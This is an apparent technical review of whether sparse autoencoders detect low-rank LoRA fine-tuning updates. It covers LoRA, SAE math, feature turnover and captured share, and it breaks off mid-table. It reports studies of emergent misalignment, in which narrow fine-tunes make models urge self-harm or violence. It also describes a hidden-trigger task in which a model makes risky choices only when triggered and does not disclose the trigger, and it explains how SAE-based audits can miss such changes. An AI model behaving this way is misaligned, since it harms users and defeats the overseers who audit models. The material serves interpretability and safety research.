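# Low-rank fine-tuning updates that sparse autoencoders may fail to register

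## What are a low-rank update, a sparse autoencoder and feature turnover?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, more specific dataset. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns text into predictions, and sometimes changes its behaviour in unintended ways. Researchers can study what changed by comparing the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, which is called model diffing. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that represents the model's activity as a short list of active units, many of which people can interpret.

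A fine-tune can be as small as one fixed vector, added in varying amounts to the output of one matrix. If the SAE can't represent that vector well, the list of active units could be almost the same before and after fine-tuning, even though the model behaves differently. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

### The residual stream and LoRA

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. The vector begins as an embedding of the token. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens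 of thousands in large ones. Every later layer can use what an earlier layer added, unless a layer in between has deleted it.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to fine-tune. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving a pretrained weight matrix $W$ untouched and training only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For an input $v$, the output becomes

$$h = Wv + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAv.$$

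If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale of the correction. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the original. After training, one can add the correction to $W$ and discard $A$ and $B$, which leaves a model of the same shape and speed as the original. On GPT-3, with $r = 4$ and only two kinds of attention matrix adapted, the checkpoint shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Hu and colleagues also found that a rank of one or two can be enough for a matrix whose full rank is 12,288.

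With $r = 1$, the matrix $B$ is a single column $b$, and $A$ is a single row $a^\top$:

$$h = Wv + \alpha\,(a^\top v)\,b.$$

The product $a^\top v$ is a single number that measures how far the input $v$ points along the read vector $a$. The update adds the write direction $b$ to the output, scaled by this number. The number varies from token to token and can change sign, but $b$ is the same for every token. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, training only $a$ and $b$ means training 24,576 numbers instead of about 151 million.

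If the adapted matrix writes directly to the residual stream, as the last matrix of a feed-forward (MLP) layer does, then $b$ is a direction in the stream. If it is an attention layer's query or key matrix, $b$ belongs to a space inside that layer and affects the stream only indirectly. The change lies along $b$ at the adapter's output, but later layers respond nonlinearly to the altered stream, so the difference between the original and fine-tuned models spreads into other directions. The quantity to follow is therefore the activation shift, $\delta = x' - x$, where $x$ is the original model's activation and $x'$ is the fine-tuned model's, on the same token at the same layer.

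### The sparse autoencoder

SAEs rest on a bet about how models store information: that a model uses many more meaningful directions than the stream has dimensions, with only a few in play on any one token. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, an SAE has an encoder and a decoder,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

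The encoder turns an activation into a long vector $f(x)$ whose entries are mostly zero. Each entry is a latent, and a latent is active on a token when its entry is above zero. The decoder has one column $d_i$ for each latent, and these columns make up the dictionary. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus the few columns whose latents are active, each multiplied by its latent's value. Dictionaries can be very large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4.

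The function $\sigma$ determines which latents are active, and is commonly ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK. ReLU sets negative entries to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent its own positive threshold and zeroes only the values below it. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest. Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, usually with a penalty for using too many latents. For ReLU, the penalty is typically the sum of the latent values, which has the side effect of shrinking them. For JumpReLU, Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the number of active latents directly. TopK needs no penalty because $k$ fixes that number in advance.

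The choice of activation function affects any before-and-after comparison. A change in the model can noticeably raise a JumpReLU latent's input, but the latent still outputs zero if that input stays below the threshold. A TopK latent can fall out of the top k with no change in its own input, because another latent's value rose above it.

No SAE rebuilds its input perfectly, and the difference, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is called the reconstruction error. Its size is hard to judge in raw units, so Gao and colleagues divide the mean squared error by that of a baseline that always predicts the average activation. They also ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the real activations, to test how much the missing part matters to the model. Their largest SAE scored 98.2% on a common measure that compares the resulting increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. But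 the language-modelling loss was what one would expect from a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, so the error evidently contains a good deal that the model uses.

To compare a fine-tuned model with the original, researchers often train the SAE on the original model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned one. An SAE reused this way is called a frozen dictionary. Because the SAE is the same for both models, any difference in the latents must come from the models. However, the SAE was not trained to represent directions that only the fine-tuned model uses.

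### Emergent misalignment

The most closely studied case of a small fine-tune with broad effects is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset leads to broad harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. In answer to questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick cash. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 6,000 training examples led to misaligned answers on 20% of samples over eight selected questions, and on 6% over a pre-registered set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the same vulnerable code was presented as material for a security course, so the code alone does not explain it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define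 the phenomenon more strictly, requiring that both the prompt and the harmful content lie outside the training domain and that the change be more than a loss of capability. They also warn that reported rates depend on the questions, the judge model and the score thresholds, and that two models with the same rate can misbehave in quite different ways. Emergent misalignment matters here because researchers have produced it with a single rank-one adapter.

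### Feature turnover

Let $S$ be the set of latents that are active on a token in the original model, and $S'$ the set on the same token in the fine-tuned model, with the same frozen SAE applied to both. Feature turnover is

$$T = 1 - \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}.$$

Turnover is one minus the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they share nothing. If a TopK SAE keeps 64 latents and fine-tuning replaces four of them, 60 latents are in both sets and 68 are in at least one, so turnover is about 0.12. The comparison is meaningful only if both models process the same text. If each wrote its own answer, the latents would differ just because the words were different.

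The effect of small prompt edits gives a scale for judging whether turnover is "near zero". *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) measures the same overlap between prompts, with the model held fixed, for 27 pretrained SAEs across eight models. Replacing noncritical words, such as swapping one first name for another, gave an average overlap of 0.78, which is a turnover of 0.22. Small punctuation edits gave a turnover of 0.31, and adding an irrelevant sentence or wrapping the request in a different format gave between 0.61 and 0.64. A fine-tune with a turnover of 0.2 has therefore changed the set of active latents about as much as changing a name in the prompt does. This comparison is only a rough guide, because editing a prompt is different from editing a model. A harmless fine-tune of the same size is a better baseline for a harmful one.

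Turnover doesn't depend on how strongly an active latent fires. If two active latents go from values of 10 and 1 to values of 1 and 10, turnover is zero, but the cosine similarity between the two sets of values is 0.2. Many studies of fine-tuning measure values. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) ranks latents by the difference in their mean activation between a misaligned fine-tune and a benign one, and a latent can top that ranking without ever switching on or off. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) uses the cosine similarity of the latent vectors, which mixes changes in value with changes in which latents are active. It also counts "flips", latents that go from active to inactive or back, which is much closer to turnover. But it produces the flips by nudging the original activations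 along the main directions of drift, one direction at a time, and it reports a count per token rather than a share of the active latents.

Another approach is to train a new SAE on the fine-tuned model and measure how far the dictionary vectors have moved. But these vectors also differ between SAEs trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), about 35% of latents appeared in only one of nine SAEs that differed in their random seed. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports a stricter comparison at one layer, where only about 20% of one SAE's decoder vectors had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.9 in an SAE from another seed. The figure was only 30% for two SAEs with the same starting point but a different order of training data. Drift after fine-tuning is evidence about the model only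 if it exceeds this baseline.

Matching latents by when they fire, instead of by their vectors, does not remove the problem. Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, trained a separate SAE for each of several one-layer models and counted a feature as persisting if its activation pattern correlated above 80% with one in the other model. Only 959 features of the base model, out of roughly 16,000 latents, persisted in either fine-tuned version. Because this compares different dictionaries, part of the apparent turnover may come from retraining the SAE.

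### What the dictionary captures

Reconstruction error can also change without turnover, and turnover can occur without a change in the size of the error. If the shift is in a direction the dictionary does not represent, the error can grow while exactly the same latents stay active. The active set can also change a lot while the error stays the same size.

An SAE can miss everything a fine-tune changed and still score almost as well as before on the usual measures, because the missed change may add little to the total error. If an activation has length 100, measured from the average activation, and the SAE leaves 10% of the squared length unexplained, the squared error is 1,000. If fine-tuning then adds a shift of length 5 at right angles to the existing error, and the SAE misses it entirely, the squared error rises only to 1,025.

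It is more informative to ask how much of the shift itself survives the trip through the SAE. Write $\hat{\delta} = \hat{x}' - \hat{x}$ for the change in the reconstruction. The captured share is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert \delta - \hat{\delta} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

with both sums running over the same tokens. This is the logic of Gao and colleagues' normalised error, with the shift in place of the activation and "no change at all" as the trivial baseline. A value of 1 means that the reconstruction moves exactly as the activation does. A value of 0 means that the SAE does no better than if its output had not moved. Negative values are possible too, when the reconstruction moves the wrong way. The part that goes missing, $\delta - \hat{\delta}$, is exactly equal to $e' - e$, the change in the error vector. So captured share picks up an error that has turned to point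 in a new direction, even if its length is what it was before.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis that an SAE can fail to register small fine-tunes combines three logically independent claims.

The behavioural claim is that a low-rank update, even a single rank-one adapter, can change a model's behaviour broadly. Testing this requires prompts from outside the training domain and a check that the model has not simply become incoherent. The turnover claim is that nearly the same latents stay active on the same text after the update, with a harmless fine-tune as the baseline. The dictionary claim is that the update shifts activations along directions that the frozen SAE represents poorly, as measured by captured share. This measure also needs a baseline, such as the captured share for ordinary activation differences of about the same size, because an SAE may lose most small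 differences whether or not fine-tuning caused them.

Low feature turnover means that fine-tuning hardly changed which latents are active, but it does not show that the dictionary lacks the update's direction. Suppose that a latent is already active with a value of 5, and that the adapter writes exactly along that latent's dictionary vector. If fine-tuning raises the value to 8, turnover is zero, yet the SAE can capture almost all of the shift as a change in one value. Turnover is also zero if the adapter writes at right angles to every dictionary vector and the encoder does not respond, but in that case the captured share is zero too. A low captured share does not guarantee low turnover either, because a shift that the dictionary codes badly may still push several unrelated latents over their thresholds.

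The difference affects how to audit a fine-tuned model with an SAE. An auditor can detect the change in the latent that rose from 5 to 8 by checking latent values as well as which latents are active. If the dictionary claim is true, the values will contain little of the shift, and the auditor will have to use the reconstruction error, the raw activations or a new dictionary.

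## How much can a rank-one weight change do to a model's behaviour?

A single rank-one adapter can make a language model broadly misaligned, and rank-one adapters on every matrix of a model can produce most of the reasoning gains of full fine-tuning. The behavioural part of the hypothesis therefore has good support. However, the rank-one limit applies only to the change in each weight matrix. The model's activations, which a sparse autoencoder takes as input, can still move in more than one direction.

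### Emergent misalignment from small adapters

Papers from 2026 treat the rank-one result as established. Vetter and colleagues, whose own adapters have rank 32, say earlier work reproduced emergent misalignment both with rank-one adapters and in models with fewer than a billion parameters. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes the internal changes from narrow fine-tuning as often small, sparse and highly localised, even though they have significant effects on behaviour.

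Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a single rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model with 14 billion parameters, on risky financial advice, and the misalignment rate soon rose sharply. They measured this rate by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded garbled text. There was no strong change on a standard jailbreaking benchmark, which uses openly harmful requests.

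Their rank-one adapter used a scaling constant $\alpha$ of 256, and their rank-32 adapters used 64. The usual division by the rank $r$ leaves the first at 256 and reduces the second to 2. These constants alone do not determine the final sizes of the updates, because training also sets the lengths of the adapter's vectors, but they do show that a rank-one update can be large in its one direction.

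Some other reported features of emergent misalignment proved less robust. Rao and colleagues alternated harmful and harmless training, and the model's rapid recovery, after only 40 harmless examples, largely disappeared when the harmful and harmless answers were matched in length. The harmless answers had originally been much longer. With matched lengths, harmful training could also misalign the model again, which it had seemed to resist before. A sudden rotation of the adapter's vectors, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, is not a reliable sign of the behaviour either, because Rao and colleagues saw it in the first phase of training but not in later phases.

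A rank-one adapter may do only part of what a larger one does. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examines a chat model's bias towards harmless tasks when it predicts the user's side of a conversation. It tests how this bias changes after fine-tuning on misalignment data, which contain nothing about the user's preferences. On Qwen2.5 14B, rank-one adapters trained on extreme-sports and financial advice left about half of the bias in place, while rank-32 adapters removed far more.

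With insecure code as the training data, the order can reverse. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained adapters of four ranks on the same examples, using Qwen2.5-32B. The lowest rank produced the most broad misalignment:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
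| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

Full fine-tuning on the same data gave a misalignment rate of about 0.3%. The rank-one model was the least coherent, but the first column counts incoherent answers as not misaligned, so they can only have lowered its rate. Each rate comes from 800 answers. The rank-32 rate was 5.1% here and 3.4% in the paper's main comparison, so the small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between rank 1 and rank 64 is hard to dismiss.

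Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a rank-one update has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code. They propose that it instead amplifies a "misaligned persona" direction that the model already has, which is easier and helps somewhat with the training data, while a larger update can learn the skill itself. Their activation measurements fit this account. The cosine similarity between the average activation shift and the persona direction fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64, and was −0.10 after full fine-tuning.

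This pattern does not always hold. The 7B and 14B versions of the model showed no peak at rank one, with misalignment rates of about 2% or less at every rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32B model on openly bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned. A low-rank update can be enough to cause broad misalignment, but it is not necessary, and with some models and datasets it is not enough.

An adapter's effect also depends on which layer it modifies. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a version of the model specialised for programming, single-layer adapters trained on insecure code also produced emergent misalignment. The effect was large at layers 21 and 41 (of 64), moderate at layer 31 and almost absent at layer 51. It was generally stronger at rank 32 than at rank 4, the opposite of the trend in the table.

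Steering vectors taken from the single-layer rank-32 adapters only partly reproduced the behaviour. Each vector was an average of activation shifts on unrelated text, using only shifts that pointed in similar directions. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, but only at 150 times its natural size for layer 21, 35 times for layer 31 and 20 times for layer 41. At a similar level of misalignment, the steered model was less coherent than the adapted one. Averaging discards the smaller directions of a rank-32 update and the way its strength varies from token to token, so the single vector may lack something needed to reproduce the behaviour fully.

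### Reasoning with one direction per matrix

Rank-one updates can also improve a model. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They put a rank-one adapter on each of the seven weight matrices in every layer, adding less than 0.03% to the model's parameter count.

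On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 91.0%, compared with 92.2% after full fine-tuning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it rose from 49.0% to 58.1%, compared with 59.1%. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it rose from 23.3% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0%. The adapters recovered 86%, 90% and 73% of the gain from full fine-tuning. The AIME figure is the least certain, because the competition has only 30 problems and the full fine-tuning gain is only 11 problems.

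Rank-one adapters are convenient to study because each one computes a single number per token, $a^\top v$. The model has 64 layers, each with three MLP matrices and four attention matrices, so 448 numbers describe everything the adapters do on a token. Ward and colleagues used a language model to describe what each number responds to. It rated 22% of them as cleanly monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one clear thing, about the same share as for the model's ordinary MLP neurons.

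They then trained an SAE on the 448 numbers. It had roughly 2,000 working latents. By the same kind of rating, 62% were cleanly monosemantic and another 22% were broad but consistent. Many responded to mathematical operators, numbers, formatting or markers of hesitation such as "Hmm". These ratings depend on a language model's judgement, and Ward and colleagues suspect that such automatic descriptions often miss a feature's true role.

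Unlike a frozen dictionary, this SAE was trained on the adapters' own activity. It shows that the adapters respond to recognisable things in the text, but not whether an SAE trained on the original model's residual stream has latents for the directions the adapters write.

With all the attention adapters switched off, the fine-tuned model scored lower but still beat the original model. Switching off all the MLP adapters instead made it worse than the original on one of the three benchmarks, and it did poorly on the other two. Among individual adapters, those on the MLP gate matrices, which control how strongly each hidden unit contributes, had the largest average effect on the model's predictions.

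Steering with the adapters' directions was inconclusive. It had noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to backtrack, often by writing "Wait". Together, the adapters clearly improve reasoning, but it is unclear how much any one direction could do alone.

Fine-tuning can work with far fewer trained parameters than rank-one LoRA uses. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that rank-one LoRA trains about three million parameters on an 8-billion-parameter model. The paper's method, TinyLoRA, takes fixed directions from each original weight matrix and trains only a short list of numbers that sets how to combine them. All the matrices can share one list. With reinforcement learning, training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical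 word problems, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters.

Morris and colleagues think the difference comes from how much each method has to absorb. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it about the task, while supervised fine-tuning has to fit every token of a worked answer, including irrelevant details. They also mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case the 13 numbers mostly brought out an ability it already had. When all the matrices share the same 13 numbers, the update changes matrices throughout the model, so an update with few parameters can still act along many directions.

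### Adapters that act as steering vectors

A LoRA can also have a high nominal rank but use only one direction in practice. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found this in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, which studies how models apply what they learned in fine-tuning to quite different questions. For example, a model trained to pick risky options in made-up scenarios can then describe itself as risk-seeking, although no training example contains that description.

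Researchers trained rank-64 adapters on the last MLP matrix of a single layer in Gemma 3 12B. They then collected the vectors that each adapter added on 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the three tasks they examined this way, almost every pair of vectors had an absolute cosine similarity close to 1. So although each adapter could add vectors in 64 independent directions, it used essentially one, with a strength, and possibly a sign, that depended on the token.

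A rank-one LoRA looks much like steering. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that an activation update can be viewed as a rank-one LoRA update constrained to a single direction. The main difference is that ordinary steering adds a vector of fixed length, whereas a rank-one adapter scales its write direction by $a^\top v$.

Wang and colleagues tested how much that difference matters by replacing the adapters with fixed vectors. In a task about unnamed numerical functions, vectors extracted from the adapters matched the adapters at early layers, but the vectors gave more variable results and generalised less well. Vectors trained directly for each task did as well as the adapters or better, except in a task with a hidden trigger, where both methods failed to generalise. Vectors from different training runs on the same function had low cosine similarity,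 so different directions can produce the same behaviour. A dictionary might represent one of these directions well and another badly.

In the trigger task, the model had to make risky choices only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding one fixed vector to the last token of every prompt gave almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the trained kind. The vector is the same whether or not the trigger is present, so the rest of the network has to distinguish the two cases. The vector seems to work by changing what the last token attends to, because restoring the original attention queries in all layers removed the effect. Neither the vector nor the LoRA taught the model to report that it had a trigger.

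### Weight rank and activation rank

A rank-one update can only add multiples of $b$ to the output of a single matrix, but each additional adapter can add another direction. In the model that Ward and colleagues trained, the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix in each layer write directly to the residual stream. Over 64 layers, the adapters on these matrices alone can write 128 different directions.

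The other 320 adapters sit inside a layer, where their effect on the stream need not have a fixed direction. In Qwen models, an MLP computes

$$\text{MLP}(v) = W_d\big[\phi(W_g v) \odot (W_u v)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Adila and colleagues work out how small weight changes affect this output. If a rank-one adapter adds $\alpha\, b a^\top$ to the gate matrix $W_g$, their result gives a change of approximately

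$$\alpha\,(a^\top v)\; W_d\big[\phi'(W_g v) \odot (W_u v) \odot b\big].$$

The factor in front is the usual single number, but inside the brackets $b$ is multiplied entry by entry by quantities that depend on the token, so the output moves in different directions on different tokens. This doesn't happen with an adapter on $W_d$, because $W_d$ is the last step in the MLP. The difference matters in practice because the gate adapters had the largest average effect when Ward and colleagues switched adapters off one at a time.

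Later layers spread the shift further, even if the model has only one adapter and it writes directly to the stream. Just after that adapter, the activation shift is $\delta = s\,b$, where $s$ is a number that varies by token. If the next layer adds $F(x)$ to the stream, and we ignore attention between tokens, the shift becomes

$$\delta' = \delta + F(x+\delta) - F(x) \approx s\,(I + J_x)\,b,$$

where the matrix $J_x$ describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in $x$. If $J_x$ were the same for every token, all the shifts would still lie along one line. But the layer is nonlinear, so $J_x$ depends on $x$.

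Suppose an adapter adds 1 to the first coordinate of a three-dimensional stream. The next layer has two hidden units that read this coordinate. One is active only on token A and writes to the second coordinate, and the other is active only on token B and writes to the third. The shift is then $(1,1,0)$ on A and $(1,0,1)$ on B, so a single layer has turned one write direction into two. Attention adds to the spread by carrying the shift's effects from one token to others.

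Researchers can measure the spread by collecting the shifts on many tokens and counting how many principal directions it takes to explain, say, 90% of the variance. This count is the effective rank of the shift. The inputs to both models must have the same formatting. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) found that when only the chat model's input has special formatting tokens, the effect of those tokens dominates the estimate.

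The best available figures on how the shift changes with depth come from full fine-tuning of a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on four tasks. Chopra subtracted the average shift and identified the directions of remaining drift that most disturbed an SAE's latents. The strongest direction explained 68% to 89% of the variance at layer 7 but only 17% to 33% at layer 22, so the shift spread across more directions with depth. The layer 7 figures also show that an update with no rank limit can produce a shift that varies mostly along one direction.

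*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) likewise notes that the shift a LoRA adapter causes in activations may have a much larger effective rank than the adapter. The paper writes this shift as $BAx$, but that holds only at the output of a single adapted matrix, and the paper adapts all four attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B. The shift's average length grew about 18-fold between layers 5 and 38, though part of this growth may be ordinary because activations often grow with depth. The adapter's rank hardly affected the length, which at layer 38 was 321 for rank 4 and 331 for rank 32. The paper is wrong to treat variance in every coordinate as a sign that the shift is not confined to a few dimensions, because one fixed vector with no zero entries, multiplied by a varying number, would also vary in every coordinate.

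The rank of a weight update depends on how it is measured. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counts the singular values of a full fine-tuning update that exceed 1% of the largest, and finds that the update has 97% of full rank. Pure noise scores 99.6%, so by this measure the update looks almost random. But the update's stable rank, which gives little weight to small singular values, is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. An update that is nearly full-rank by the first measure can therefore still concentrate much more of its change in a few directions than noise would.

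The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) compares carefully selected sets of trained LoRA parameters with random sets, in Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics. The random sets changed the weights by a similar amount but barely changed the models' predictions. Most of the selected parameters were in the early layers, yet the predictions changed most in the later ones, so the effects of training seem to build up with depth. But in earlier work that the paper cites, later layers often corrected rank-one edits made by hand to early layers.

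The part of a shift that affects behaviour can be small. In Drake and Eberstadt's rank-one model, the cosine of 0.17 means that only about 3% of the average shift's squared length lay along the persona direction. In their rank-32 and fully fine-tuned chat models, most of the average shift pointed back towards the model before chat training, and this was equally true after training on secure code. An SAE could therefore reproduce most of a shift and still miss the part that changes behaviour. For a single adapter that writes directly to the stream, one can check whether the dictionary represents $b$ at that layer. At later layers, or with many adapters, one has to check the measured shift instead.

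## How could a shift change behaviour and leave the active latents as they were?

A latent switches on or off only when the activation shift moves its input across a threshold. Later layers can respond to any direction in the residual stream, so this threshold doesn't limit them. A shift that is too small or in the wrong direction to switch any latent can therefore still change the model's output.

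### Coded and uncoded parts

The activation shift is the change in the reconstruction plus the change in the reconstruction error:

$$\delta = \hat{\delta} + (e' - e).$$

Here $\hat{\delta}$ is the coded part of the shift and $e' - e$ is the uncoded part. The decoder's constant is the same for both models and cancels, which leaves

$$\hat{\delta} = \sum_i \big(f_i(x') - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i.$$

Only latents whose values changed contribute to this sum. If the same 50 latents are active before and after fine-tuning, the coded part must be a combination of those 50 dictionary vectors, whatever the direction of $\delta$.

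Feeding $\delta$ itself to the SAE gives misleading results. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this with a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. The strongest latent had a value of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for a vector of zeros. The encoder's bias terms normally offset a component that all activations share, but subtracting one activation from another cancels that component, and lengthening the resulting vector does not restore it.

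A shift can also lower a latent's value, but an SAE that encodes the shift directly cannot represent the decrease because its latents cannot be negative. About 51% of the latents that Mayne and colleagues found active on their contrasting prompts were stronger on the prompts without the behaviour, so much of the steering vector consisted of decreases. They suggest encoding the two activations separately and then subtracting, as in the formula above. This solves both problems but introduces two reconstruction errors instead of one.

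### When a latent switches

Let $w_i$ be the encoder's vector for latent $i$, and let $z_i = w_i^\top x + b_i$ be the latent's pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before applying $\sigma$. The shift changes $z_i$ to $z_i + w_i^\top \delta$.

In a JumpReLU SAE, an inactive latent with threshold $\theta_i$ switches on if

$$w_i^\top \delta > \theta_i - z_i,$$

and an active one switches off if the shift lowers its pre-activation to the threshold or below. In a TopK SAE, an inactive latent $i$ replaces an active latent $j$ if

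$$(w_i - w_j)^\top \delta > z_j - z_i.$$

A shift that raises every pre-activation equally therefore switches no latents in a TopK SAE.

Whether a latent switches thus depends on how well its encoder vector lines up with the shift and how close the latent already is to the cutoff. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) replaces the hard cutoff with a sigmoid, so each latent has a probability $p_i$ of firing. To first order, adding a vector $v$ changes $p_i$ in proportion to $p_i(1-p_i)\,w_i^\top v$. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest at $p_i = 0.5$ and almost zero for a latent that is firmly on or off.

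The flip counts from Chopra test one direction of drift at a time, so they can miss a latent that flips only when several directions combine.

### The limit is the sparse code

An SAE with 16,384 latents on a stream of 3,584 dimensions has far more dictionary vectors than dimensions, so the vectors normally span the whole space and some combination of them equals $\delta$ exactly. But that combination may need thousands of vectors, some with negative coefficients, whereas the SAE might use only 50 latents per token, all with positive values. When people say a dictionary "lacks" a direction, they usually mean that no small set of its vectors can rebuild it.

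An appendix to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) works out how much this matters in an idealised case. The dictionary there consists of $k$ orthogonal unit vectors. An activation is the sum of one fixed dictionary vector and a random component spread evenly over all the others. A TopK code keeps the fixed vector in full as long as its coefficient is among the $K$ largest. Of the random component's squared length, it keeps on average at most

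$$\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big).$$

For $K = 50$ and $k = 3{,}584$, this bound is about 28%, but the actual average is about 11%. Even that average requires all 50 slots to be free for the random component, and on real text the text's content takes up most of them.

A penalty on the sum of the latent values suppresses spread-out directions even more, because it subtracts a fixed amount from every coefficient. If that amount is 0.3, a vector of length 5 along one dictionary direction ends up with a coefficient of 4.7. If a vector of the same length is spread evenly over 3,583 directions, most coefficients are below 0.3 and become zero, leaving less than 0.04% of the squared length. Both results concern whole activations, but the same algebra applies to a shift.

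A better encoder would not help much. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) kept the dictionaries of several Gemma 2 9B SAEs fixed and searched for a better set of coefficients for each activation, using the same number of active latents. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5%.

They also found that an SAE's errors are partly systematic. A linear function of the activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, which suggests that the SAE mostly fails to learn some subspaces. If the error is roughly $Mx$ plus a constant, for some matrix $M$, then the part of a shift $\delta$ that the SAE misses is roughly $M\delta$. The SAE would mostly miss a shift inside one of those subspaces, even if the shift lies along a direction that the original model often uses.

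A good overall fit does not rule this out. In one vision model that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines, a single direction accounts for 96% of the variance in activations. The SAE leaves only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but it leaves 34% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

### A worked example

In this example, the stream has 3,584 dimensions, the JumpReLU SAE has 16,384 latents, of which 50 are active on a given token, and the shift has length 5. We assume that each latent's encoder and decoder vectors are the same unit vector, that different latents' vectors are nearly orthogonal, and that few latents are close to their thresholds.

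Suppose first that the shift is random relative to the dictionary. The change in each latent's pre-activation is then approximately normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation $5/\sqrt{3584} \approx 0.084$. The largest of the 16,384 changes is typically about four standard deviations, or 0.33, so no latent switches on unless it was already within about 0.33 of its threshold. With the active set fixed, each active latent captures on average 1/3,584 of the shift's squared length, so the 50 active latents together capture 50/3,584, or 1.4%.

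Now suppose the shift has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the vector of one inactive latent, whose threshold is 2 and whose pre-activation starts at 0. The shift raises the pre-activation by 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the latent switches on with a value of 3. The reconstruction moves by 3 along that vector, which accounts for 9 of the shift's squared length of 25, or 36%. Of the 51 latents now active, 50 were active before, so turnover is only 2%. If the latent had already been active, its value would have risen by 3 and the SAE would have captured the same 36% with no turnover.

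A latent may not register a shift even when the two are aligned. A shift in the same direction with length 3 raises the pre-activation by only 1.8, so the latent stays off. A shift of length 5 in the opposite direction lowers the pre-activation to −3, and the latent's value stays at zero.

| Shift | Latents that switch | Turnover | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 5, random relative to the dictionary | None | 0% | 1.4% |
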